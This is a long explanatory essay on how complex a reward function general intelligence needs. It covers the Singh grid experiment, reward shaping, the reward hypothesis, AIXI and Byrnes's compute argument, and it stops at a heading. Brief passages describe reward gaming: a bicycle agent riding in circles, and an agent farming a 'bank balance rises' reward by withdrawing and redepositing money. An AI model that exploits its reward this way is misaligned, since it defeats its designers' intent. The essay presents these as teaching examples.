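# How complex a reward function general intelligence needs, and whether a search could find it

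## Reward, learning and the two levels of search

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called its reward. The rule that computes the reward is the system's reward function. Reinforcement learning produced the programs that outplayed people at Go in the 2010s, and some researchers expect an improved form of it to produce machines as broadly capable as a person.

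Researchers disagree about what reward a generally intelligent machine would need. Some think a few lines of code are enough, provided the learning algorithm is good and the machine learns in a rich environment. Others think that animals learn as well as they do because they evolved a long, detailed set of inborn rewards, and that a machine would need something comparable. If nobody can write such a reward by hand, an automated search would have to find it by trying candidates. Each trial could mean training a whole system from scratch, so the search might need an enormous amount of computation. That amount affects forecasts of when general intelligence or superintelligence will arrive.

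### An agent, two boxes and a reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy world in which a simulated animal lives on a six-by-six grid. Barriers divide the grid into four rooms, and two of its four corners hold boxes. The agent is the animal's decision-making part, and the environment is everything the agent acts on. At each time step the agent observes where it is, whether it is hungry, the state of the boxes and whether there is food on its square. It then moves north, south, east or west, opens a box, or eats. A closed box always holds food, but the food is live prey and escapes once the box is fully open. To get a meal, the agent must open a closed box and eat on the next step, while the box is still half-open.

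The plainest reward function for this world gives a positive number when the agent has just eaten and zero otherwise. What the agent learns from it is a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The learning algorithm here, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, which estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action there. After each step it adjusts one entry:

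Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over all actions b available there. The step size α is small, and the discount γ, set at 0.99, makes later reward count slightly less than immediate reward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one so that it keeps discovering things.

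The agent moves about aimlessly at first, but eventually it happens to open a box and eat, which raises the entry for eating at a half-open box. On later visits, the entry for opening the box also rises, because opening it leads to a situation that now has a high value. The entries for walking towards the box rise next. Value keeps spreading backwards from the meal until the table holds a route to food from anywhere on the grid.

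### How much a few lines decide

The Q-learning rule contains nothing specific to food or boxes, and with a different r the same rule would serve quite different ends. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes its reward as zero until the last step of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) imagines a programmer swapping the two signs, an edit of a character or two. Instead of becoming superhuman at Reversi, the program would become superhuman at losing it, which amounts to playing a different game, "Anti-Reversi". Byrnes adds that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be,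 with the rest on how to maximise it.

Either camp could cite this thought experiment, whose result is safe to assume. It shows that the reward strongly affects what a system learns, which is a separate matter from how much it learns. Both versions of the program have the same very short reward and both become experts, so their skill must come from the learner and from practice against an opponent that keeps improving.

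A reward that arrives only at the end of a game is hard to learn from, because the learner gets one number for all its moves. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a worked example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a small network to play the video game Pong. Suppose the network plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. The algorithm marks all 2,400 decisions in the won games as good and all 17,600 in the lost games as bad, then shifts the network towards the good ones. It therefore marks even a perfect return as bad if the network went on to lose that game. Over thousands of games, though, good returns turn up more often in wins, and the wrong marks average out. The reward was very short, but Karpathy's program needed roughly 200,000 games, over three nights on a laptop, to become slightly better than the opponent built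 into the game.

### The search outside the lifetime

So far a person has chosen the reward. Singh and colleagues went on to let a computer choose it. They defined an agent's fitness as the number of meals it ate over a lifetime of 10,000 steps, a lifetime being one full run of learning, from an untrained agent to a trained one, under a reward that stays fixed. A candidate reward function assigned one number to each of seven situations, such as "hungry, with one box half-open". They tried 54,000 of these functions, let agents live out whole lifetimes under each, with the boxes in different corners from one grid to the next, and kept the function whose agents ate most. In symbols, they were looking for

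r* = arg max E[ F(h) ], with the maximum taken over reward functions r

where h is the history of a lifetime that the agent spends learning from r in a randomly drawn environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E[ ] is the average over many such lifetimes. Singh and colleagues describe this as two nested searches. Within a lifetime the agent searches for a good policy. Between lifetimes an outer search looks for a good reward.

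The reward function that performed best gave the agent 0.7 or 0.3 after a meal, depending on the boxes, and 0.1 or 0.2 when it was hungry and had just got a box half-open. The reward for opening a box is a proxy reward, because it rewards a necessary step towards a meal rather than the meal itself. The best function that depended only on eating did worse, and the simplest one, which gave zero for everything except a meal, did much worse.

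In a second version of the experiment, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The winning reward still made opening boxes preferable to idling, so the agents spent the first half of their lives playing with the boxes and were ready when food appeared. Rewards that encouraged even more opening did less well because their agents kept both boxes open and did not take the time to eat.

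The proxy helped because the learner was limited. Given unlimited time, Q-learning converges on the best policy for whatever reward it has, so plain food reward would in principle have worked eventually. The best eating-only function included a tiny penalty, −0.005, for every hungry step. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but this penalty made actions the agent had already tried look worse than untried ones, which pushed it to explore. Two reward functions can therefore have the same best behaviour, even though an agent learns it much faster from one than from the other.

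The search also took a lot of computation to set just seven numbers for a world of 36 squares. It tested 54,000 reward functions and averaged each over 200 sampled grids, which comes to about 10.8 million lifetimes, or some 10^11 time steps. That total excludes the different learner settings that Singh and colleagues tried for each function.

### Evolution and engineers

Animals fit the same scheme. Natural selection is the outer search, the genome carries its results from one generation to the next, and each animal learns during its life from inborn rewards such as the pleasure of food and the unpleasantness of pain. Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, explains in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* why these rewards cannot simply be survival and reproduction. Those signals come too late, because an animal that had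 to learn from them would already be dead or would have failed to mate. Brains instead supply intermediate rewards for warmth, play, exploration and much else. The half-open box is a small example of an intermediate reward.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes compares the genome to an AI's source code, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thought and action to the trained system. He assigns the role of natural selection to engineers rather than to an automated process.

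| | Grid experiment | Animals | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer search | Trial of 54,000 reward functions | Natural selection | Mostly engineers, with some automated tuning |
| What it changes | Seven reward values | The genome | Source code, including the reward |
| One lifetime | 10,000 steps of Q-learning | One animal's life | One training run |
| What the lifetime produces | A policy for one grid | Adult behaviour | A trained system |

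In the scheme above, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training, belongs inside the lifetime. Writing on AI safety often treats it instead as the counterpart of evolution, and the trained network as the counterpart of the brain, which makes a single training run the outer search. This mapping causes confusion, and Byrnes argues against it.

He expects engineers to take evolution's place partly because of historical precedent. People who wanted to fly studied wings and aerodynamics and tested designs, rather than breeding flying machines over many generations. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that automated search suits algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to design. An image classifier meets both conditions, but a learning algorithm meets neither, since one run can occupy a computing cluster for weeks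 and the principles behind it are fairly simple. The rule gives no clear answer for reward functions. Testing one properly takes a whole lifetime of learning, so search requires a lot of computation, but if the believers in complex rewards are right, the function may also be too complicated for anyone to design.

Programmers today mostly write the reward function by hand. In a later essay, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes notes that they use outer search only to set a few adjustable numbers, because nobody can afford millions of large training runs. Some projects mix hand-writing and search. Branwen describes one from 2018, in which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in a video game. During matches, each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. Between matches, an evolutionary process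 judged the agents by whether they won and replaced weak ones with mutated copies of strong ones. The mutations changed the copies' internal rewards. The copies kept what their predecessors had learned, so the search did not have to train agents from scratch at every step.

### General intelligence and superintelligence

Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals. Here, general intelligence means that a single system can learn and carry out nearly any intellectual task a competent adult could, including long and open-ended ones, without engineers rebuilding it for each task. Byrnes uses founding and running a company as his test case. Superintelligence means performing clearly better than the best people at nearly all such tasks. AlphaZero meets neither definition because it is superhuman at only a few board games.

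The definition doesn't limit how much training comes beforehand. Byrnes often points out that a person learns to drive in about a week with little instruction, but commenters on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* replied that the learner already has years of everyday experience, and that people have spent a century redesigning roads to suit human drivers. Much of the human learner's apparent advantage may therefore have little to do with reward.

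Neither term implies good intentions. Byrnes is mainly concerned with what reward would make a powerful system care about people, and that reward may need far more detail than one that only makes the system capable. The argument about how much computation the search would take requires only a reward that makes the system capable.

### The argument in five premises

The case that general intelligence must wait for a vast search runs as follows.

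1. General intelligence needs a complex reward function.
2. People cannot write that function themselves.
3. An outer search must therefore find it, and will need some large number of lifetimes, N.
4. Each lifetime costs a large amount of computing, C.
5. The total, roughly N × C, will stay unaffordable for a long time.

Someone who thinks a short reward function is enough doesn't need to estimate N, and neither does someone who accepts that the function must be complex but expects people to write it. The calculation matters only if both of those views are rejected, and then a tenfold error in N changes the result as much as a tenfold error in C. The highest figures come from treating evolution as the search, which Byrnes, drawing on an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, says would take the equivalent of about a quadrillion trainings of GPT-5.

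Calendar time also constrains the search. Byrnes guesses that early versions of a human-level learner would take weeks or months, perhaps over a year, to run through one lifetime. At that pace, an outer search would get only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a few settings but far too little to design anything intricate. He assumes that each trial runs a full lifetime from scratch, which the capture-the-flag project avoided.

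The two sides disagree most about the first premise. Silver and colleagues hold that sophisticated abilities can arise from simple rewards in complex environments. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to perceive, remember, plan and handle nuts, and it would need much the same abilities to pursue many other rewards, so the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". Marblestone leans the other way. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), he offered a hunch that evolution may have built many different training signals for different brain areas and switched them on at different ages, the equivalent of "a lot of Python code". He was speaking of loss functions, scores that a system learns to lower, which include prediction errors as well as rewards in the narrow sense,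 so his claim is somewhat broader than the premise.

Byrnes doesn't fit neatly into either camp. In *Two subsystems* he separates the inborn drives that intelligence requires, perhaps curiosity and an attraction to human faces and speech, from the many others that people have. The required part might be short. He thinks a competent researcher could conceivably get it right in a couple of tries, but that it might also turn out to be extremely hard, so the second premise remains open too.

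Satinder Singh is an author of both the grid experiment and *Reward is enough*, and the two are easier to reconcile than they appear. *Reward is enough* is about what a good learner would pick up, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". The grid experiment tested what a weak learner could manage in 10,000 steps. Much of the disagreement over the first premise is about how good a learner has to be, and how long it has to live, to do without the extra help.

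## What makes a reward function simple or complex

A reward for winning at Go takes one line of code if the code can look up the winner in a Go simulator. If the code receives only video of a wooden board, it must find the stones in each frame, detect the end of the game and count the score. The complexity of a reward function therefore depends on what information its code can access. Two people who disagree about whether general intelligence needs a complex reward may just be making different assumptions about that access.

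### Description length

The standard measure of complexity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the object being described. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For a reward function r, the program has to output the right reward for every possible input.

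Conditional description length allows the program to use something for free:

K(r | C) = min { length(p) : U(p, C, x) = r(x) for every input x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a candidate program, and x is what has happened, in the form the reward function receives it. C is the context, meaning everything p can use without adding to its length. If C is empty, p has only raw sensor values to work with. C could also contain a simulator's internal state, a proof checker, a trained model that recognises cups and kitchens, or a human judge.

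In Singh and colleagues' grid experiment, the outer search chose among 54,000 reward functions. Given that list and the simulator's record of hunger and boxes, 16 bits are enough to pick out the winner, because 2^16 is 65,536. If the reward had to work from a camera image, its program would also need to recognise a half-open box, which would take far more than 16 bits.

A reward function's description length also depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi show that switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a compiler from one language to the other. The constant is negligible for very long objects, but for a one-line reward it can be larger than the rest of the description. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes how to cheat by inventing a language in which a single symbol stands for some long string. The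 string then looks simple, but the compiler still contains all its bits.

Practical proposals for simple rewards can leave bits uncounted in much the same way. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot whose only goal is to maximise cleanliness, and they suggest in a footnote that occasional human inspection could measure it. The reward is short only because a person's idea of a clean kitchen is treated as context and left out of its length.

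Another limitation of description length is that no program can compute it in general. Writing a reward function puts an upper limit on its description length, but failing to find a shorter version doesn't show that none exists, so people who think the reward must be complex can't prove it that way. Description length also ignores running time. "Play out every possible continuation and score the best one" is a short program that would rate any Go position perfectly, but no computer could finish running it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a variant that counts only programs that finish within a fixed limit of time and memory. This is closer to what an engineer needs, since a reward function has to run repeatedly during training.

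### Short, frequent, learnable and wanted

People who call a reward simple may mean that its code is short, that it gives frequent feedback, that a learner can easily master it, or that pursuing it leads to what the designer wanted. A reward can have any of these properties without the others.

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, while a dense one gives informative values at most steps. Counting non-zero rewards isn't enough to identify a dense reward, because a reward of +1 at every step, whatever the agent does, gives the agent nothing to learn from. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

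How easy a reward is to learn from also depends on the environment. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) calls an environment easy if many simple policies do well in it. A reward for opening a lock has the same short code whether the lock has ten combinations or ten billion, but it is harder to learn from when there are ten billion.

| Reward | What its code refers to | When feedback comes | How it can miss the designer's wish |
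|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | The rules of Go | Once a game | It can't, if winning is all the designer wants |
| Predicting the next word | A collection of text | At every word | People's writing includes errors and abuse |
| "The proof checks" | A proof checker and a formal statement | Once an attempt | The formal statement may not capture the intended theorem |
| "A human approves" | A person | Whenever the person looks | Bad work can be persuasive |
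| "Bank balance rises" | A bank's records | Whenever money moves | Loans and fraud also raise the balance |

All five rewards take about a line of code if the things they refer to are already available, but their lengths differ enormously if those things must be written too. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people have written proof checkers by hand. Replacing the human judge would take a program that reproduces the person's judgements, and nobody knows how to write a short one. Human approval may also not be a fixed function of what the agent has just done. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people's feedback tends to depend on the agent's whole policy. For example, a teacher might praise a beginner for a move but not praise an expert for the same one.

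Go and theorem proving both give one result per attempt, but they are not equally easy to learn. A Go program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games, so it keeps getting both wins and losses to learn from. A program attempting theorems far beyond its ability fails every time, so its reward is always zero. Engineers can fix this by mixing in easier theorems, which changes the environment but not the reward function.

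Next-word prediction gives the learner feedback on every word, and because the training text contains the right answer, the learner can work out how to change its prediction. A reward only rates the action the agent took, without showing which action would have been better.

The reward "bank balance rises" can be read in two ways, which lead to very different behaviour. If the reward is each day's change in the balance, falls cancel rises, so the total is the final balance minus the starting one. If the reward is one point for every day the balance rises, the agent can collect points indefinitely by withdrawing money one day and depositing it again the next.

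### Hints that leave the goal alone

In the 1990s, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that the program learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to give such hints safely. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the original one:

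F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor from the Q-learning rule. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a run of T steps, discounting each one according to when it arrives. Each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first and the last:

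total extra reward = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The designer sets the potential of every final state to zero if the task ends, and discounting shrinks the last term towards zero if it never does. Either way, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best.

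For example, suppose a three-by-three grid has its start and goal in opposite corners, four moves apart. Each move gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the run ends at the goal. We define Φ as minus the number of moves still needed, so it is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal.

| Move | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square closer | −1 | +1 | 0 |
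| Into a wall | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| One square further away | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The shortest route's score has risen from −4 to 0, and a six-move route's from −6 to −2. Both have gained 4, so the shortest route is still better by 2.

However, the agent learns very differently under the two rewards. Suppose a Q-learner starts with every entry at zero and always takes a move with the highest entry. Under the original reward, the first try at a move lowers its entry by the same amount whichever way it leads, as long as the next square still has an untried move, so the agent can't yet tell which direction is better. With the extra reward, the entry for a good move stays at zero and the entry for a bad one drops below zero after a single try, so the agent never repeats a bad move. The grid has 20 bad moves, so the agent makes at most 20 mistakes in total.

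The potential in this example adds only a few bits of code, but a potential isn't guaranteed to help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that learning speed depends on which potential the designer chooses. Reversing the sign of Φ in the grid would leave the shortest route optimal, but moving away from the goal would score 0 and moving closer would score −2, so the agent would start by heading the wrong way.

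Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable from each state. Knowing this function for a maze amounts to having solved the maze. A table of its values may be very long, yet a short program could compute them from a map by searching every route. A detailed reward may therefore be the stored result of a long computation, and you can't tell from its length alone how much of it a learner could have worked out. A designer can also get the potential from an existing system. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to help supply it, which keeps the designer's own code short.

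The designer can put the hints in the learner's starting Q-values instead of in the reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose Q-values start out equal to the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the extra rewards. In the grid, the designer could write −4, −3, −2 and −1 into the starting table and go back to the original reward.

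### What a single number can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel and colleagues tested a version restricted to Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. They proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, however long its code.

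One of the paper's examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. In a smaller example, an agent passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press a different colour in each room. If red-then-blue and blue-then-red are both optimal, the two buttons must be equally good in each room. But that makes red-then-red optimal too, so the reward does not rule it out.

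Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could express only some of these sets. They also gave an efficient algorithm that, given a task and a fully known, finite environment, constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For some tasks, however, every environment in a group has a suitable reward but no single reward function works in all of them.

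Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- Any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Preferences don't run in circles.
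- Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a utility u for every history, and the reward for each step can then be the change in u. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward needs a fifth condition: putting the same experience t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Utility then takes the form

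u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The button task breaks the fifth condition, because the first press reverses which second press is better. Memory solves this: if the state records the first colour, a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour expresses the task in one line. Bowling and colleagues show that adding to the state can also let a reward express a goal that penalises variable returns. Memory does not help with a goal such as maximising earnings while keeping the expected value of a second score above a limit, because such a goal can break the third and fourth conditions.

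None of this supports the premise that general intelligence needs a complex reward. If no Markov reward can express a task, making the reward function longer won't help, and the button task needed a better state. Abel and colleagues also set aside how reward affects learning. General intelligence requires at least one reward that can produce it, but it doesn't require a reward for every conceivable task.

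### Moving complexity around

Wiewiora's result moves information from the reward to the learner, and the button task moves it into the state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the information in any policy can be placed almost entirely in either the reward function or the planner, the part of the agent that turns the reward into a policy. The planner can have the whole policy built in and ignore the reward, which can then be zero everywhere. Alternatively, a trivial planner can take whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action the policy would choose and 0 for all others. In any reasonable programming language, the two planner-reward pairs have nearly the same total description length, although one has the simplest possible reward and the other has a reward as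 complex as the policy.

The mathematics of description length has a matching rule, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives for two objects. Applied twice, to a reward r, a learner L and an environment E, it becomes

K(r, L, E) ≈ K(E) + K(L | E) + K(r | L, E)

The terms on the right can go in any order. The order changes how many bits each part appears to contain, but the total stays the same, apart from a small error. If a learner already recognises faces, a reward for looking at faces adds few bits. If the reward comes first, it has to include the face recogniser, which the learner can then reuse without adding more bits.

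AlphaZero's reward fits on one line because the simulator contains the rules of Go and the learner contains the search and training methods. An animal's genome has to specify both its learner and its inborn rewards, but it doesn't have to specify the physical world. Comparing AlphaZero's one line with an animal's set of drives is therefore misleading. A fair comparison takes the same things as given in both cases, then adds up everything else that engineers or an outer search must supply for the reward, the learner and the environment.

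## The case that a simple reward is enough

Defenders of simple rewards agree that a capable machine has to know a great deal about the world, but they think it can learn nearly all of this without a detailed reward function. Silver and colleagues rely on a rich environment. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who devised a mathematical theory of ideal agents, attributes all the generality to the learner. Byrnes thinks the reward must include some built-in help, but perhaps only a short list.

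### Pebbles and kitchen robots

Silver and colleagues call their claim the reward-is-enough hypothesis. With the conjecture about learning that they add to it, the argument runs:

1. In an environment as complicated as the natural world, collecting a lot of reward takes many different abilities, even if the reward is simple.
2. Behaviour that maximises reward there must therefore show those abilities.
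3. A powerful enough learner, improving by trial and error, will get close enough to the maximum to acquire them.

The boldest example in "Reward is Enough" is an agent that receives +1 whenever it collects a round pebble. At first it only has to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it may have to find its way to beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Eventually it might quarry rock to make new pebbles, or build a company that collects them. The paper's kitchen robot is rewarded only for cleanliness. It needs language to learn from conversations that a mess is coming, and social skill to encourage small children to make less mess.

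None of these abilities appears in the reward. Silver and colleagues expect language to arise from a reward for something else. This is a stronger claim than saying that a designer could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving a point for every grammatical sentence. Their precedent is Go, where researchers once treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these skills from a reward for winning.

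In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the explanation, given by a character in Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) rates reward maximisation highly for simplicity as a definition of intelligence, but doubts that it matches what people ordinarily mean by the word.

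The charge of circularity is fair against the definition but not against the first premise, which can be false. Shane Legg and Hutter give a counterexample in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe a very complex world in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is a perfect policy. The environment's complexity therefore has to affect how much reward the agent can get. Pebble collecting meets this condition because an agent can always collect more pebbles by cleverer means. A squirrel rewarded for a full stomach would have little use for memory or planning if it lived beside an endless heap of nuts.

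Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among actions the learner is already able to take. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar. AlphaZero was given the rules and a search method, so it never had to discover that it was playing a game. This is a good objection to the idea that reward is enough on its own, though a longer reward function wouldn't give the mouse wings either. Silver and colleagues don't go that far, and they accept that a newborn gazelle may have to know how to flee a lion before it has had any chance to learn.

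### Whether one number is enough

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the assumption that reward is a single number. They think an intelligent agent has to balance several objectives, and that adding these up with fixed weights rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose a robot can be fast and careless, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for safety; slow and careful, scoring 0 and 10; or moderate at both, scoring 4 and 4. Whatever share of the weight each objective gets, one of the extremes scores at least 5 and the moderate option scores 4, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise.

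A different formula, which takes the lower of the two numbers as the final score, favors the moderate option by giving it 4 and the extremes 0. The reward is still one number and one line of code, although the state has to keep running totals for speed and safety. Strict priorities are harder to express this way. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent some rankings of the form "safety first, speed only to break ties". Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fourth condition, because no gamble on safety is exactly as good as a gain in speed. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, then 11 × safety + speed ranks all the definite outcomes correctly, but it can still rank gambles wrongly.

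Giving the agent three numbers instead of one adds little complexity, though, because three one-line rewards take only three lines. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a single number is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation, and for the beginnings of language.

Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent adapts faster if it sees its rewards separately. It can learn in advance how it would act under other priorities and switch at once when the priorities change, whereas an agent that sees only the total has to learn again. They accept that the second agent might develop separate internal rewards for itself, as evolution did for animals, but they think designers would do better to supply them.

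### The best behaviour and the learned behaviour

The third premise is the weakest. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might score higher by founding a company, but it might never try. Once it was good at combing beaches, it would have to stop collecting pebbles for a long time to study geology or raise money. Small changes to its behaviour would mostly lower its score, so it might keep combing beaches indefinitely.

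Sparse rewards cause trouble even earlier. If an agent chooses among four actions and gets a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, random attempts will succeed about once in a trillion (4^20) tries. Until then, the agent has nothing to learn from.

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They also say that learning over a very long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. But they argue that a good learner produces much of this feedback itself. It can estimate the value of situations that lead to reward, as the Q-learning table did in the grid world. It can also plan with a model it builds of its surroundings, and watch other agents. For example, a pebble collector that had seen people run companies wouldn't have to discover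 the idea of a company by chance.

This answer is plausible, but it leaves the problem to a learner that the hypothesis doesn't describe. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (Rajagopal, 2023) lists questions that remain open even if the hypothesis is true: which learning algorithm to use, how the agent can generalise quickly to new tasks, and what the reward function should look like.

### An ideal learner

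Hutter avoids the question of how good the learner has to be by assuming the best one possible. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes down this agent, called AIXI, in one line. At each step k, AIXI takes an action a_k and receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, until its life ends at step m. It chooses

a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k, r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m, r_m) [ r_k + … + r_m ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

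The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might be the world AIXI lives in, and the last sum includes only programs that would output exactly this history of observations and rewards in response to AIXI's actions. A program ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves its weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. The "max" and Σ signs represent planning, in which AIXI alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over everything that might happen next, until step m. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all computable worlds that fit its experience, giving simpler worlds more weight.

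The AIXI formula contains no reward function. AIXI receives the reward as a number with each observation and has to work out the rule behind it, just as it has to work out the laws of motion. The same agent could be rewarded for pebbles, clean kitchens or chess without being changed. Hutter notes that the reward can be very scarce, such as a single result at the end of a chess game. A complicated reward rule would, if anything, make learning harder, because a rule ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

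Legg and Hutter built a measure of intelligence on the same idea. *Universal Intelligence* defines the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where μ runs over all computable environments, each with its own reward, K(μ) is the environment's description length, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there, which can't exceed 1. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is useless at everything except chess. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have paid off gets a higher one. AIXI has the highest score possible.

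AIXI doesn't need a reward for exploring. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives either 0 every time or 1 every time, with equal probability. An agent with 100 pulls would collect 50 by staying with the first lever. If it tries the second lever once and then uses whichever is better, it can expect 0.5 + ½(99) + ½(49.5) = 74.75. Exploring is worthwhile here because what the agent learns helps it collect more reward later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from it and stops once it is sure enough about its environment.

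However, no computer can run AIXI. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* outlines a limited version that runs every program up to l bits long for up to t steps and picks the best output. This takes about 2^l × t steps per action. At 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a long sentence, 2^l is about 10^301.

Unlimited computation also removes the main reason for a detailed reward. In the grid experiment, the reward for opening boxes made up for the learner's limits. AIXI can foresee that an open box leads to a meal as soon as it has grounds to believe so, and it has no use for a hint that only saves computation. AIXI does establish that general intelligence doesn't need a complex reward in principle, so anyone who thinks a real machine needs one has to argue from its limited computation or experience.

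Even AIXI can have too little experience. Hutter compares it to a newborn animal with almost no innate knowledge and says that in a robot body it would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. He thinks reward shaping matters in this "childhood", and leaves open whether AIXI needs an extra reward for curiosity.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found a deeper problem. Because AIXI weights programs by their length, a bad choice of programming language can make it perform very badly. They construct a language in which AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from some fixed policy, such as sitting still, will bring zero reward forever, and that the world is otherwise normal. While it sits still, it sees no evidence against this belief. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and AIXI gives the belief a weight of 1/(1 + ε), then it values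 any departure at no more than ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε = 0.01, it will sit still for as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so.

Leike and Hutter say that adding a separate drive to explore eases the problem, though AIXI had seemed to make such additions unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues instead suggest training a predictor on as much data as possible from the world we care about, so that its starting assumptions fit that world. They regard training a large model to predict internet text as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor, to which engineers would then add planning. But they say that algorithms derived from the theory still don't scale. The best one Hutter could report in 2012 had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without being given the rules.

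### What Byrnes would build in

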